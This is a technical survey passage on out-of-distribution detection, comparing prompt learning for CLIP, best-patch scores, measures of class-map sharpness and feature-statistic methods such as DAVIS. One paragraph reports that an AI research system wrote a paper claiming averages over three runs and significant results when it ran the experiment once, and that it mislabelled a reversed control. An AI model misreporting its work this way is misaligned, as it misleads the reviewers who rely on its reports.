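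Training CLIP's prompts takes less computation than training its encoders. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoOp, which replaces prompt words such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled images per class. This changes the text vectors that the detector compares with the patch vectors, but leaves the patch vectors unchanged.

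CoOp learns from whole images only. *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a training signal from patches that seem irrelevant to the labelled class. At each patch of a training image with label $y$, it ranks the known classes by probability. If $y$ is not among the top $K$, the patch joins the set $J$ of irrelevant patches. With ImageNet's thousand classes, $K$ is 200. Training then minimises

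$$L = -\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{|J|} \sum_{j \in J} H_j$$

with $\lambda = 0.25$. The first term rewards a correct answer for the whole image. The second rewards high entropy at irrelevant patches, so that sky behind a bird, for example, matches no class name in particular.

The GL-MCM paper tests both kinds of learned prompt with the global score alone and with the best-patch score added. The values are FPR95 averaged over the four usual OOD sets for ImageNet.

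| Prompts | MCM | MCM plus best patch | Reduction from the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | 42.74% | 35.25% | 7.49 points |
| CoOp | 36.83% | 30.03% | 6.80 points |
| LoCoOp | 33.98% | 28.68% | 5.30 points |

The columns show the effect of training, and the rows show the effect of the score. Adding the best patch to the score helps with every kind of prompt. With fixed wording, which requires no labelled images, it reaches a lower FPR95 than CoOp does with the global score.

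LoCoOp's patch training lowers FPR95 by 2.85 points compared with CoOp when the detector uses the global score alone, but by only 1.35 points when it also uses the best patch. The benefits of patch training and of using the best patch therefore overlap, probably because both help with images in which irrelevant regions distort the global score.

LoCoOp's definition of an irrelevant patch can also conflict with the any-patch rule. Suppose a training photograph labelled "cradle" also contains a teddy bear, which is another ImageNet class. If "cradle" is not among the top 200 classes at a patch on the teddy bear, LoCoOp trains that patch to look unfamiliar even though it shows a known object. Many ImageNet photographs contain several known classes, so these conflicts are probably common.

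Prompts for whole photographs may also suit patches poorly. *Local-Prompt* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the global prompts fixed and trains separate ones for local regions. It uses the global prompts to find training material that can stand in for unfamiliar content. Zeng and colleagues report that, with four labelled images per ImageNet class, its average FPR95 is 5.17 points lower than the best earlier method's. Local-Prompt also introduces a regional score, so this comparison combines the effects of training and scoring.

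### Giving unfamiliar content its own prototype

Methods that use CLIP's patches without training rely on prompts meant for whole photographs, which fit patches poorly. The *Intra-Image Mining* paper points out that these methods also have no prototypes for OOD content. Their softmax therefore has no entry for "none of these".

Suppose a patch has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the best-matching of 60 class names, 0.20 with each of the others and 0.28 with a prototype for unfamiliar content. At a temperature of 0.01, adding the prototype to the softmax lowers the best class's probability from 0.48 to about 0.02. At a temperature of 1, adding one entry to make 61 would change that probability very little, so a detector would have to compare the patch's similarity to the best class directly with its similarity to the prototype.

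When Miyai and colleagues gave the LoCoOp paper to the AI system behind ELCM, the system produced a related method called Nuisance-Prompt Tuning. It learns an extra prompt for background and trains the irrelevant patches to match it. The generated paper reports that FPR95 fell from 42.0% with LoCoOp to 31.5%, and that AUROC rose from 90.9% to 93.0%.

This baseline is much weaker than the LoCoOp results in the table above, so the gain may not hold against a well-trained LoCoOp. The generated paper reports averages over three runs and statistically significant differences, but the human reviewers found that the system ran the experiment only once. They also found that a control experiment described as removing the training schedule actually reversed it.

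### Background patches as practice for unfamiliar images

Training an ordinary classifier on background patches can also make it less confident. Collecting real OOD images for training is costly, and no collection can cover everything the classifier might be given. But every training photograph already contains regions that don't show its labelled object.

Pei found that patch confidence is higher on objects than on backgrounds, and uses this difference to sort patches during training. Patches with a high probability for the photograph's true class serve as familiar examples, and those with a low probability serve as unfamiliar ones. An additional network output learns to separate the two groups while the rest of the network learns to classify. The procedure needs the true class only during training, when it is known.

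Ye, Sun and colleagues instead train the network to give background patches short feature vectors. The reason is that a patch logit can be no larger than the product of two lengths:

$$|w_k \cdot z_j| \le \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert z_j \rVert$$

If a background vector shrinks towards zero, its logits shrink for every class. An unfamiliar image made up of similar regions then also has small global logits, ignoring the biases, and so a lower energy score. The detector can still use a standard global score after this training, so an improvement from the training is not evidence that the best-patch score helps.

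Both methods assume that the background of a familiar photograph is a useful stand-in for an unfamiliar image. This is plausible for forests, walls and textures, which often appear in OOD test sets, but less so for an unfamiliar dog breed, whose fur and legs look much more like the known objects than like their backgrounds. Also, when receptive fields are large, a background cell's features may contain information about the object nearby, so training the cell to be unconfident could suppress some of the evidence that the classifier needs for that object.

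## What it means for class evidence to be spatially sharp

Spatial sharpness is the degree to which the evidence for one class is concentrated in a few patches. It depends on the whole class map, whereas the best-patch score depends on a single patch. Researchers have measured sharpness in several ways, mostly to judge explanations or to train networks, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same map. There is far less evidence that sharpness separates ID from OOD images than that the best-patch score does.

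### Turning a class map into shares

To see how the evidence in the class map for class $k$ is distributed, set any negative patch logits to zero and divide by the total:

$$m_j = \max(0, \, w_k \cdot z_j), \qquad q_j = \frac{m_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

The share $q_j$ is the fraction of the positive evidence at patch $j$, so the shares add up to 1. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, scale class maps this way to help train classifiers on classes with few examples. The true class is unknown during detection, so the natural choice for $k$ is the class with the highest global logit.

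### Three measures of concentration

The peak-to-mean ratio compares the strongest patch with the average patch:

$$R = \frac{\max_j q_j}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j q_j} = N \max_j q_j$$

It runs from 1 for a perfectly even map to $N$ for a map with all its evidence in one patch.

Normalised spatial entropy measures how evenly the shares cover the patches:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} q_j \log q_j$$

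Patches with no evidence contribute zero. Here a low value means a sharp map, and an even map scores 1.

The Hoyer score compares the sum of the values with the square root of the sum of their squares. Because the shares add up to 1, it simplifies to

$$C = \frac{\sqrt{N} - 1 \big/ \sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

It runs from 0 for an even map to 1 for a single patch. Wan and colleagues use it as their measure of concentration.

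The table applies all three measures to four small maps. The first and last are the images from the earlier four-patch example, which no global score could distinguish. All four maps sum to 8, so they give the same global logit.

| Patch logits | Peak-to-mean ratio | Normalised entropy | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 4, 2, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
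| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The measures agree on the sharpest and flattest maps but differ on those in between. For example, moving half of the second patch's evidence to the third changes the entropy and the Hoyer score, but the peak-to-mean ratio stays at 2 because it depends only on the peak and the total.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checks fifteen common measures of concentration against six properties that such a measure should have. One property is that moving evidence from a stronger entry to a weaker one should lower the score, and the peak-to-mean ratio fails this test. Another is that duplicating every entry should leave the score unchanged, which matters when a detector moves to a finer grid. If each patch of (4, 4, 0, 0) splits into two patches with the same value, the normalised entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and the Hoyer score falls from 0.59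 to 0.45, although the picture and the evidence are the same. A sharpness threshold set on a 7 by 7 grid is therefore unsafe to reuse on a 14 by 14 grid.

Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, had all six properties. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{j=1}^{N} q_{(j)} \, \frac{N - j + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

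It gives 0.5 for (4, 4, 0, 0) both before and after the split.

### Whether the strong patches touch

None of these measures depends on where the patches are. Hurley and Rickard treat this independence from position as a basic requirement because the order of the entries has no meaning in many signals, but in an image it does. Two strong patches side by side could belong to one object, while two at opposite edges could belong to different objects or be strong by chance.

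Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, use an entropy over connected regions that takes position into account:

1. Mark every patch whose value is above the map's mean.
2. Group marked patches that touch, including diagonally, into regions $C_1, C_2, \ldots$
3. Let $P(C_i)$ be the number of patches in region $i$ divided by the number of marked patches.
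4. Compute $H_{\text{region}} = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$.

Wan and colleagues handle position differently, by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring patches:

$$E = \sum_{(i,j) \text{ adjacent}} (q_i - q_j)^2$$

A low $E$ means a smooth map. In a 2 by 2 grid every patch touches all the others, so the four patches in the next table are in a row.

| Patch logits, in a row | Hoyer score | Region entropy | Squared differences |
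|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The middle two maps have the same Hoyer score, and would have the same entropy and peak-to-mean ratio, but both position-sensitive measures separate them. Neither measure can replace the Hoyer score. Region entropy is zero for any single region, whether it covers one patch or nearly half the image, so it measures fragmentation more than concentration. It also counts patches without weighting them by strength, so a compact region of nine patches with one stray patch elsewhere scores 0.33 whether the stray patch is the strongest in the image or barely above the mean. The squared differences penalise a lone spike even more than two separate patches. Wan and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas by subtracting $E$ from the Hoyer score. In the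 table, the result is 0.34 for the touching pair, −0.16 for the separated pair and 0 for both the spike and the even map.

Kang and colleagues show that region entropy can find attention maps that overlap with objects. They studied the maps of single heads in models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,000 pairs of a picture and a phrase describing something in it, they selected the ten heads with the lowest region entropy. The maps of heads they selected more often tended to overlap better with the described object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. But every phrase described an object that was present, so the experiment doesn't show what the maps look like when the object is missing, which is the case an OOD detector has to recognise.

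### Strength, baselines and the choice of map

Dividing by the total removes all information about strength. The maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (0.08, 0, 0, 0) have identical shares, so every measure based on shares gives them the same sharpness, even though the first adds 2 to the global logit and the second adds 0.02. A faint accidental match on an otherwise blank image can therefore score as sharp as an unmistakable small object.

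Setting negative values to zero makes this worse. If the patch logits are (0.1, −3, −2, −4), only the first patch stays above zero, and the map becomes perfectly sharp even though the image contains strong evidence against the class. If every logit is negative, all the values become zero and the shares are undefined. Such maps are most likely when no known class fits well, so a detector that used sharpness alone might accept some of the images it should flag.

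A detector can avoid this by checking strength separately. Kang and colleagues do so when selecting heads, first discarding those whose attention to the image as a whole is too low and then comparing the region entropies of the rest.

The zero point of the map matters just as much, because CLIP's cosine similarities are rarely near zero. Suppose four patches have cosines of 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 with the name "dog". The raw values have a peak-to-mean ratio of 1.33 and a normalised entropy of 0.99, so the map looks almost flat. Subtracting the lowest value from the same four values gives (0.10, 0, 0, 0), with a ratio of 4 and an entropy of 0, which is the highest possible sharpness on both measures.

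In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) proposed the peak-to-mean ratio for saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image matters to a network's output. They subtract each map's minimum and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 divided by the mean of the rescaled map. They intended the ratio to measure how easily a person could read an explanation, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) recommends it for the same purpose.

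Their results also show that sharpness depends strongly on the method used to draw the map. With the same ResNet-50 and the same bird photographs, the ratio was 5.28 for Grad-CAM, a widely used relative of class activation maps, and 8.54 for Ablation-CAM, which measures the effect of removing each channel. A detector would therefore have to use the same method, zero point and grid throughout for its sharpness values to be comparable.

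### Other uses of "sharpness" and "entropy"

Spatial entropy measures how evenly the evidence for one class is spread across the patches. It is most often confused with entropy over classes, which measures how evenly the probability at one patch is spread across the class names. In a close-up of a zebra's flank, "zebra" may receive nearly all the probability at every patch. The entropy over classes is then close to 0 everywhere, while the spatial entropy of the zebra map is close to 1.

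Each point in the heatmap from *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) shows the entropy over classes at that pixel. The paper describes its method as spatial entropy heatmapping, and drawing class entropy as a picture can make it look spatial.

Sharpness has another meaning in the study of training, where a sharp minimum is a set of weights at which the training loss rises steeply if the weights change slightly. That sharpness is a property of the trained network, so it is the same for every picture the network later receives. The focus of a photograph doesn't determine how sharp its class map is either. A blurred picture of a distant dog can have a class map with a single bright patch.

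Attention maps are a closer comparison. A head's attention weights already add up to 1, so researchers can apply the entropy formula to them directly. *DetectViT* (2026), a method for finding hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a network, uses low entropy as a sign that a head focuses on few patches. But attention weights show where a head draws information from, and that information need not favour any known class. *AttEntropy* (2022) uses low attention entropy to find small objects on roads, including objects of new kinds. There, concentrated attention indicates an object, which may well be unfamiliar.

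The order of averaging and measuring sharpness also matters for attention maps. For a model trained so that its heads specialise in different regions, *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports an average normalised entropy of 0.75 over single heads, but 0.92 when the heads' maps are averaged first. Averaging several sharp maps with different peaks produces a diffuse map. The same would happen to class maps if a detector averaged them across several networks before measuring their sharpness.

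### Saliency entropy on attacked images

The earliest experiments on attribution maps concern adversarial inputs, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. These images usually still show a known object, so the experiments are only indirectly relevant to OOD detection.

Yap, Xu and Prabhu (2019), in *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, observed that a saliency map normally highlights the main subject and that an attack makes the map wider and less focused. They tested SqueezeNet, a small classifier, on ImageNet validation images. For each pixel, their saliency map takes the largest absolute gradient of the class score across the three colour channels. One attack changed the image gradually until the network predicted a chosen wrong class. The other, the fast gradient sign method, shifted every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$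 in the direction that increases the network's error.

| Images | Average entropy of the saliency map (bits) |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.27 |
| Attack towards a chosen class | 15.46 |
| Fast gradient sign, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 15.50 |
| Fast gradient sign, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 15.51 |

The differences are in the direction we would expect if attacks scatter the evidence, but they are small, at 0.19 to 0.24 bits. Yap and colleagues report only averages, without the spread across images or a detection rate. If unaltered images differ from one another by a whole bit, an average gap of 0.2 bits is of little use for detection.

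It is also unclear whether they measured spatial entropy. Their formula uses the proportion of pixels with each brightness value, which gives the entropy of the map's histogram. Histogram entropy and spatial entropy can rank maps in opposite orders. For (2, 2, 2, 2), every patch has the same value, so the histogram entropy is 0 bits, the lowest possible, while the spatial entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible. For (8, 0, 0, 0), the histogram entropy is 0.81 bits and the spatial entropy is 0. The four reported averages don't show which entropy was measured, because all are close to 15.61 bits, the maximum for either entropy with 224 by 224 pixels.

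### A wide spread of values is not evidence spread over the image

ML-LOO also looks for abnormal attribution maps, with much stronger results. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, start from leave-one-out attribution. They set one pixel $i$ to a reference value such as 0, run the classifier again and record how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

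Here $x_{(i)}$ is the image without pixel $i$. They then summarise the values $\phi_i$ by their interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which was usually larger for attacked images. The standard deviation and the median absolute deviation worked nearly as well.

The interquartile range measures how much the attribution values differ from one another, regardless of where they lie in the image. This dispersion is easy to mistake for scattered evidence because both can be described as "spread".

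| Attribution map | Interquartile range | Standard deviation | Spatial sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels with 20 each, the rest 0 | 0 | 4.36 | High |
| 100 pixels with 1 each | 0 | 0 | None |

The interquartile range doesn't distinguish the most diffuse map from a highly concentrated one, because it leaves out the top quarter of the values, where a small object's evidence would be. The standard deviation does distinguish them. When the total is fixed and no value is negative, a larger standard deviation means that the evidence is more concentrated, although the word "dispersion" suggests the opposite.

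ML-LOO's statistic differs from sharpness in two other ways. The values it summarizes can be negative, since removing a pixel sometimes raises the probability. Yang and colleagues also don't divide the values by their total, so doubling every value doubles the interquartile range. A larger range may therefore mean only that the classifier reacts more strongly to small changes. That would fit their explanation that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between classes.

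The interquartile range at the network's output failed against attacks designed to produce confident errors, so the full ML-LOO method also computes attributions for neurons in intermediate layers and uses logistic regression to combine the ranges. For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained this combination on 1,000 pairs of original and attacked images and tested it on another 1,000 pairs. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, AUROC was between 98.1% and 99.9% for six attacks. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of natural images, the method caught between 46% and 96% of attacked images.

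These are good results for detecting known attacks, but they don't support the claim that familiar images have spatially sharper evidence, because ML-LOO doesn't measure where the evidence lies. Its regression also has to be trained on examples of the attack it detects, and an OOD detector usually has no examples of the abnormal images.

### Disordered maps and abnormal gradients

*GAIA* (2023) starts from the observation that an ImageNet classifier's attribution map highlighted a sensible region for an ImageNet photograph, but was disordered and had no clear meaning for an OOD photograph from iNaturalist. GAIA scores the gradients from which such maps are made, although a sharpness score would be the obvious choice if this pattern held generally.

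It has two versions. GAIA-Z counts gradients that are not zero. For a channel of the feature map with $N$ cells $A_1, \ldots, A_N$, the abnormality is

$$\epsilon = \frac{1}{N} \left| \left\{ j : \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_j} \neq 0 \right\} \right|$$

Familiar images produce many more zeros than OOD images. GAIA-A instead averages the gradients over all cells in a channel, takes the absolute value, and divides by the square root of a similar average at the last layer. Both versions combine the results for all channels and layers into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares.

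GAIA-Z is a crude measure of sparsity because it only counts how many entries are active, so a tiny gradient counts as much as a huge one. Hurley and Rickard point out this weakness in all counts of this type. GAIA-Z also applies to gradients in single channels, whereas a class map combines the channels into evidence for one class. GAIA-A averages over the cells, which discards position.

The table gives FPR95 for both versions and for the energy score. The last two rows show two of the four OOD sets included in the ImageNet average.

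| Known classes and OOD images (FPR95, %) | Energy | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of five sets | 39.79 | 3.26 | 12.73 |
| CIFAR-100, average of five sets | 83.29 | 29.10 | 68.97 |
| ImageNet, average of four sets | 71.03 | 52.92 | 37.42 |
| ImageNet, Textures only | 80.87 | 11.32 | 40.41 |
| ImageNet, iNaturalist only | 64.91 | 65.09 | 29.47 |

The two CIFAR rows use a ResNet-34, and the ImageNet rows use BiT-S, a large convolutional network. GAIA-Z performs very well on the small CIFAR images and on textures. It does no better than energy on iNaturalist, the source of the disordered map that motivated the method. GAIA-A does much better there, although averaging removes the spatial disorder that the map shows. On ImageNet as a whole, an existing method that prunes the network's features before scoring had an average FPR95 of 32.18%, lower than either version of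 GAIA.

GAIA's success shows that gradients carry information about unfamiliar images. The maps on OOD images may often be disordered, but the results don't establish a link between that disorder and GAIA's success. GAIA also performs worse on Vision Transformers, which were used for most of the best-patch results.

### No benchmark of class-map sharpness alone

No published benchmark appears to rank images by the spatial sharpness of a class map alone and report how well that separates ID from OOD images. Among several related studies, *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026) describes attribution maps on brain scans that highlight the tumour when the classifier is confident and correct, and that scatter or shift away from it when the classifier is wrong. This observation comes from looking at the maps, without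 measuring their sharpness, and the scans all belong to known classes. A map that shifts away from the tumour could also still be sharp.

Other detectors use maps but don't score their sharpness. *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) averages the strength of a specially trained heatmap over the whole image, so a small, strong response and a weak, widespread one can receive the same score. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging Using Multi-Exit Class Activation Maps* (Chen, 2025) uses the class map to hide the relevant regions, then measures how much the network's features change, treating a large change as a sign of a familiar image. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) computes statistics for each channel of the feature map before using any class information.

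The closest test is in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes level, how well an image matches its best class in absolute terms, from sharpness, how far the best match stands out. Its sharpness score for CLIP adds two standardised parts. The first, sharpness over classes, is how much better the best class name matches than the average name. The second is the highest point of a patch map after smoothing with a 3 by 3 window, so a high score on this part requires high values in neighbouring patches. The level score similarly adds the whole image's best cosine to the average best cosine of ten confident patches.

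The method combines these scores with an existing detector's score by converting each to its rank among 1,000 in-distribution (ID) images and keeping the lowest rank. An image therefore passes only if it looks normal on every score. The tests used two ImageNet tasks, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST (handwritten digits). The averages below weight ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST equally.

| Scores used (average FPR95, %) | With MCM | With GL-MCM |
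|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| With sharpness | 37.5 | 35.7 |
| With level | 32.0 | 29.1 |
| With both | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Sharpness helped both detectors, though less than level did. Replacing both scores with random noise raised MCM's rate to 54.1%, so the gain didn't come just from adding another test. But the sharpness score combines sharpness over classes with a spatial peak, and no published result tests the spatial part alone. Removing all patch-based terms raised the average over five detectors from 30.6% to 36.4%, but this also removed the ten-patch average from the level score. De la Jara and colleagues attribute 19% of the MCM errors that their method corrected on CLIP to spatial sharpness and the rest to level. Since MCM already measures the lead of the best class name, the spatial part is the more likely source of that 19%. However, the spatial part measures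 the height of a peak, which is closer to a smoothed best-patch score than to the Hoyer score or spatial entropy, and a diffuse map with one high region would pass it.

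## Peak and spread of features before pooling

A channel is one entry of a network's feature vector, measured at every patch. A class map combines all the channels into evidence for one class, but several detectors instead summarise each channel separately before pooling, by its highest value or by how much its values vary across the image. Average pooling discards both quantities, and restoring them has greatly reduced errors on some networks. Neither quantity records where in the image the values occurred, so these methods don't measure patch confidence or the sharpness of a class map.

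### Changing the average that the detector receives

DAVIS, released in January 2026, changes the pooled vector and then applies an existing detector to the result. Let $z_{ji}$ be the value of channel $i$ at patch $j$. For every channel, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, compute the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation over the $N$ patches:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} z_{ji}, \qquad m_i = \max_j z_{ji}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} (z_{ji} - \mu_i)^2}$$

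An ordinary detector uses only the means. DAVIS replaces them with one of two alternatives:

$$h_i = m_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_i = \mu_i + \gamma \sigma_i$$

The detector then uses the new vector $h$ in place of $\bar z$. For the energy score, it applies the classifier's existing weights to $h$ to get new logits, $w_k \cdot h + b_k$. For nearest-neighbour scoring, it measures the distance from $h$ to the closest vectors from training images and treats a large distance as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The network still uses the ordinary averages to predict the class, so its accuracy doesn't change. On a ResNet-50, the method adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

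The table shows how differently the alternatives treat a response in a single patch. It compares two channels with the same mean over a 7 by 7 grid. In one, a single patch has the value 8 and the rest are zero, while in the other every patch has the value 8/49.

| Value passed to the detector | One patch at 8 | All patches at 8/49 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mean plus 0.5 standard deviations | 0.73 | 0.16 |
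| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.16 |

The standard deviation gives a small, strong response more weight than the mean does, but much less than the maximum does. To choose $\gamma$, Hassan and colleagues added random noise to familiar photographs and treated the results as unfamiliar, rather than using real OOD images. This gave values of 0.5 for older ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50, 2 for newer ones and 3 for networks trained on CIFAR. They found that performance generally improves as $\gamma$ increases from zero and soon levels off.

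Summarizing each channel by its median or entropy often gave an FPR95 above 95%. The median fails because, when fewer than half of the patches activate a channel and the rest are at zero, it is zero however strong the response is. Combining the mean, standard deviation and maximum barely improved on the simpler versions.

### Why a channel maximum is not a best patch

DAVIS takes each channel's maximum separately, so the maxima can come from different patches. Suppose a class has weight 1 on each of two channels and no bias, and two images have two patches each.

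| Quantity | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch vectors | (4, 4) and (0, 0) | (4, 0) and (0, 4) |
| Channel means | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Channel standard deviations | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Channel maxima | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Logit from the maxima | 8 | 8 |
| Patch logits | 8 and 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Best patch logit | 8 | 4 |

Both versions of DAVIS give the two images the same score, although the best patch in image A has twice the logit of the best patch in image B. In the class maps, the evidence is in one patch for image A and evenly spread for image B. If one channel responds to hooked shapes and the other to feathers, image A could show a parrot's head and image B a coat hook beside a pillow. The channel maxima give image B a logit of 8 for "parrot", which no single patch supports.

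With negative weights, channel maxima can instead understate the evidence for a class. Suppose the class gives weight 1 to one channel and weight −1 to the other. The patches of image B then have logits of 4 and −4, so the best patch still provides clear evidence for the class. The channel maxima give a logit of 4 − 4 = 0, because they combine the strongest evidence for the class with the strongest evidence against it.

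More generally, shuffling each channel's values among the patches, in a different order for every channel, would destroy every object in the feature map but change no mean, standard deviation or maximum, so the DAVIS score would stay the same. Good results with DAVIS therefore can't show that a detector benefits from using the location of evidence, or the presence of several kinds of evidence in the same place.

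### Results on six ImageNet networks

Hassan and colleagues tested DAVIS with ImageNet as the ID data and five OOD sets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and OpenImage-O. They used nearest-neighbour scoring for the two newest networks, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and SCALE for the other four. SCALE multiplies the pooled features by a factor that depends on the share of their total in the strongest channels, then computes the energy score.

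| Network and detector (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | Means only | Mean plus standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, nearest neighbours | 69.14 / 86.96 | 37.17 / 91.59 | 66.67 / 85.48 |
| ConvNeXt-B, nearest neighbours | 67.21 / 86.76 | 39.43 / 90.23 | 80.67 / 83.22 |
| EfficientNet-B0, SCALE | 98.68 / 56.31 | 46.99 / 88.06 | 55.64 / 83.65 |
| ResNet-50, SCALE | 24.76 / 94.71 | 22.80 / 95.03 | 25.12 / 94.33 |
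| DenseNet-121, SCALE | 36.09 / 91.83 | 30.27 / 93.08 | 29.66 / 93.17 |
| MobileNet-V2, SCALE | 36.92 / 92.04 | 34.82 / 92.45 | 33.49 / 92.61 |

Adding the standard deviation helped every network. The maximum was slightly better on DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, but it barely changed the FPR95 of Swin-B and made ConvNeXt-B much worse. The standard deviation is therefore the safer choice for a user who can't test both versions, and Hassan and colleagues also recommend it.

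The paper's headline percentages are relative reductions against the best competing method for each network. On Swin-B, the reported 25.09% reduction is a fall from 49.62% with GEN, which scores the classifier's output probabilities, to 37.17%, or 12.5 percentage points. The 16.05% reduction on ConvNeXt-B is 7.5 points, and the 7.92% reduction on ResNet-50 is 2.0 points. In a separate comparison on ResNet-50, AdaSCALE, another recent method, outperformed DAVIS by 4.52 points.

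Some gains look larger than they are because the original detector had failed. SCALE was little better than chance on EfficientNet-B0, where the best competing method had an FPR95 of 59.11%. On Swin-B, SCALE had an AUROC of 28.54%, so it usually ranked OOD images above familiar ones. For each network, Hassan and colleagues also report the best pairing of DAVIS with an existing detector, which probably favours DAVIS a little.

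The large improvement on Swin-B varied across the OOD sets. FPR95 fell from 68.01% to 16.01% on iNaturalist and from 54.54% to 17.71% on Textures, but only from 80.97% to 66.20% on Places. On ConvNeXt-B, SCALE without DAVIS did better on both scene collections than nearest neighbours with DAVIS (45.64% against 56.99% on Places). Since more than half of the Places images in the earlier audit showed a known class, some of the remaining errors on Places may be correct detections.

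One possible reason the standard deviation helps newer networks so much is that their features can be negative. Older networks usually end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If a channel has the values 3, −3, 3 and −3, they cancel to a mean of 0, as if the channel had not responded, but their standard deviation of 3 still reflects the strength of the response.

An experiment on smaller networks gives this explanation little support. Hassan and colleagues trained four versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one with ReLU and three with functions that allow negative values. They added DAVIS to DICE, a detector that keeps only the most useful weights of the last layer. With ReLU, the standard deviation lowered FPR95 from 30.92% to 13.49%. With tanh, whose values run from −1 to 1, the gain was smaller, from 19.53% to 12.51%. The maximum worked well in all four versions, with an FPR95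 of about 10.5% to 11%, so negative values alone don't explain its failure on ConvNeXt-B either. Newer networks also normalise their features differently, and these tests don't isolate that effect.

DAVIS needs a network that averages over positions, so it doesn't apply directly to Vision Transformers that classify from a class token, such as the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP used in most of the best-patch experiments. This makes the gains from DAVIS and GL-MCM hard to compare.

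### Results on near-OOD images

For ImageNet, the near-OOD tests average results over SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-O.

| Network and detector (FPR95 / AUROC, %) | Means only | Mean plus standard deviation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, nearest neighbours | 83.39 / 77.16 | 58.99 / 82.23 | 77.78 / 76.96 |
| ConvNeXt-B, nearest neighbours | 84.09 / 75.37 | 70.59 / 77.18 | 92.14 / 71.55 |
| ResNet-50, SCALE | 78.21 / 74.21 | 76.33 / 75.58 | 75.82 / 76.30 |

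(The paper labels the two DAVIS results for ResNet-50 as nearest-neighbour scoring. This is probably a mistake for SCALE. On SSB-hard, the version with the standard deviation had an FPR95 of 78.16%, almost the same as SCALE alone at 78.11%, while nearest neighbours alone had 92.77%.)

Compared with the best competing method, FPR95 was 20.2 percentage points lower on Swin-B (a 25.5% relative reduction) and 9.6 points lower on ConvNeXt-B (12.0%). The Swin-B gain includes a drop from 77.46% to 50.56% on NINCO, whose images Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked one by one. This is strong evidence that the spread of channel values can help detect unfamiliar images that resemble known classes, at least on Swin-B.

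On ResNet-50, nearly all of the small improvement came from ImageNet-O, where adding the standard deviation lowered FPR95 from 95.10% to 90.35%. FPR95 fell by less than one percentage point on NINCO and did not fall on SSB-hard.

### Does a larger gap mean better detection?

Hassan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the size of the features. In most channels, ID images have a higher mean, standard deviation and maximum than OOD images. They illustrate this with a ResNet-50 and the Textures set, and state that it also holds for other networks and datasets.

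Their argument compares the average ID image with the average OOD image. For a feature vector $h$, define the gap as

$$\Delta_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[h]$$

If ID images have higher standard deviations than OOD images, adding $\sigma$ to $\mu$ widens the gap between them, since $\Delta_{\mu+\sigma} = \Delta_\mu + \Delta_\sigma$. The maximum also widens the gap, but this is an empirical finding. The proof extends the result from features to logits by assuming that each class's weights sum to zero or more, and concludes that the gap between ID and OOD logits also grows.

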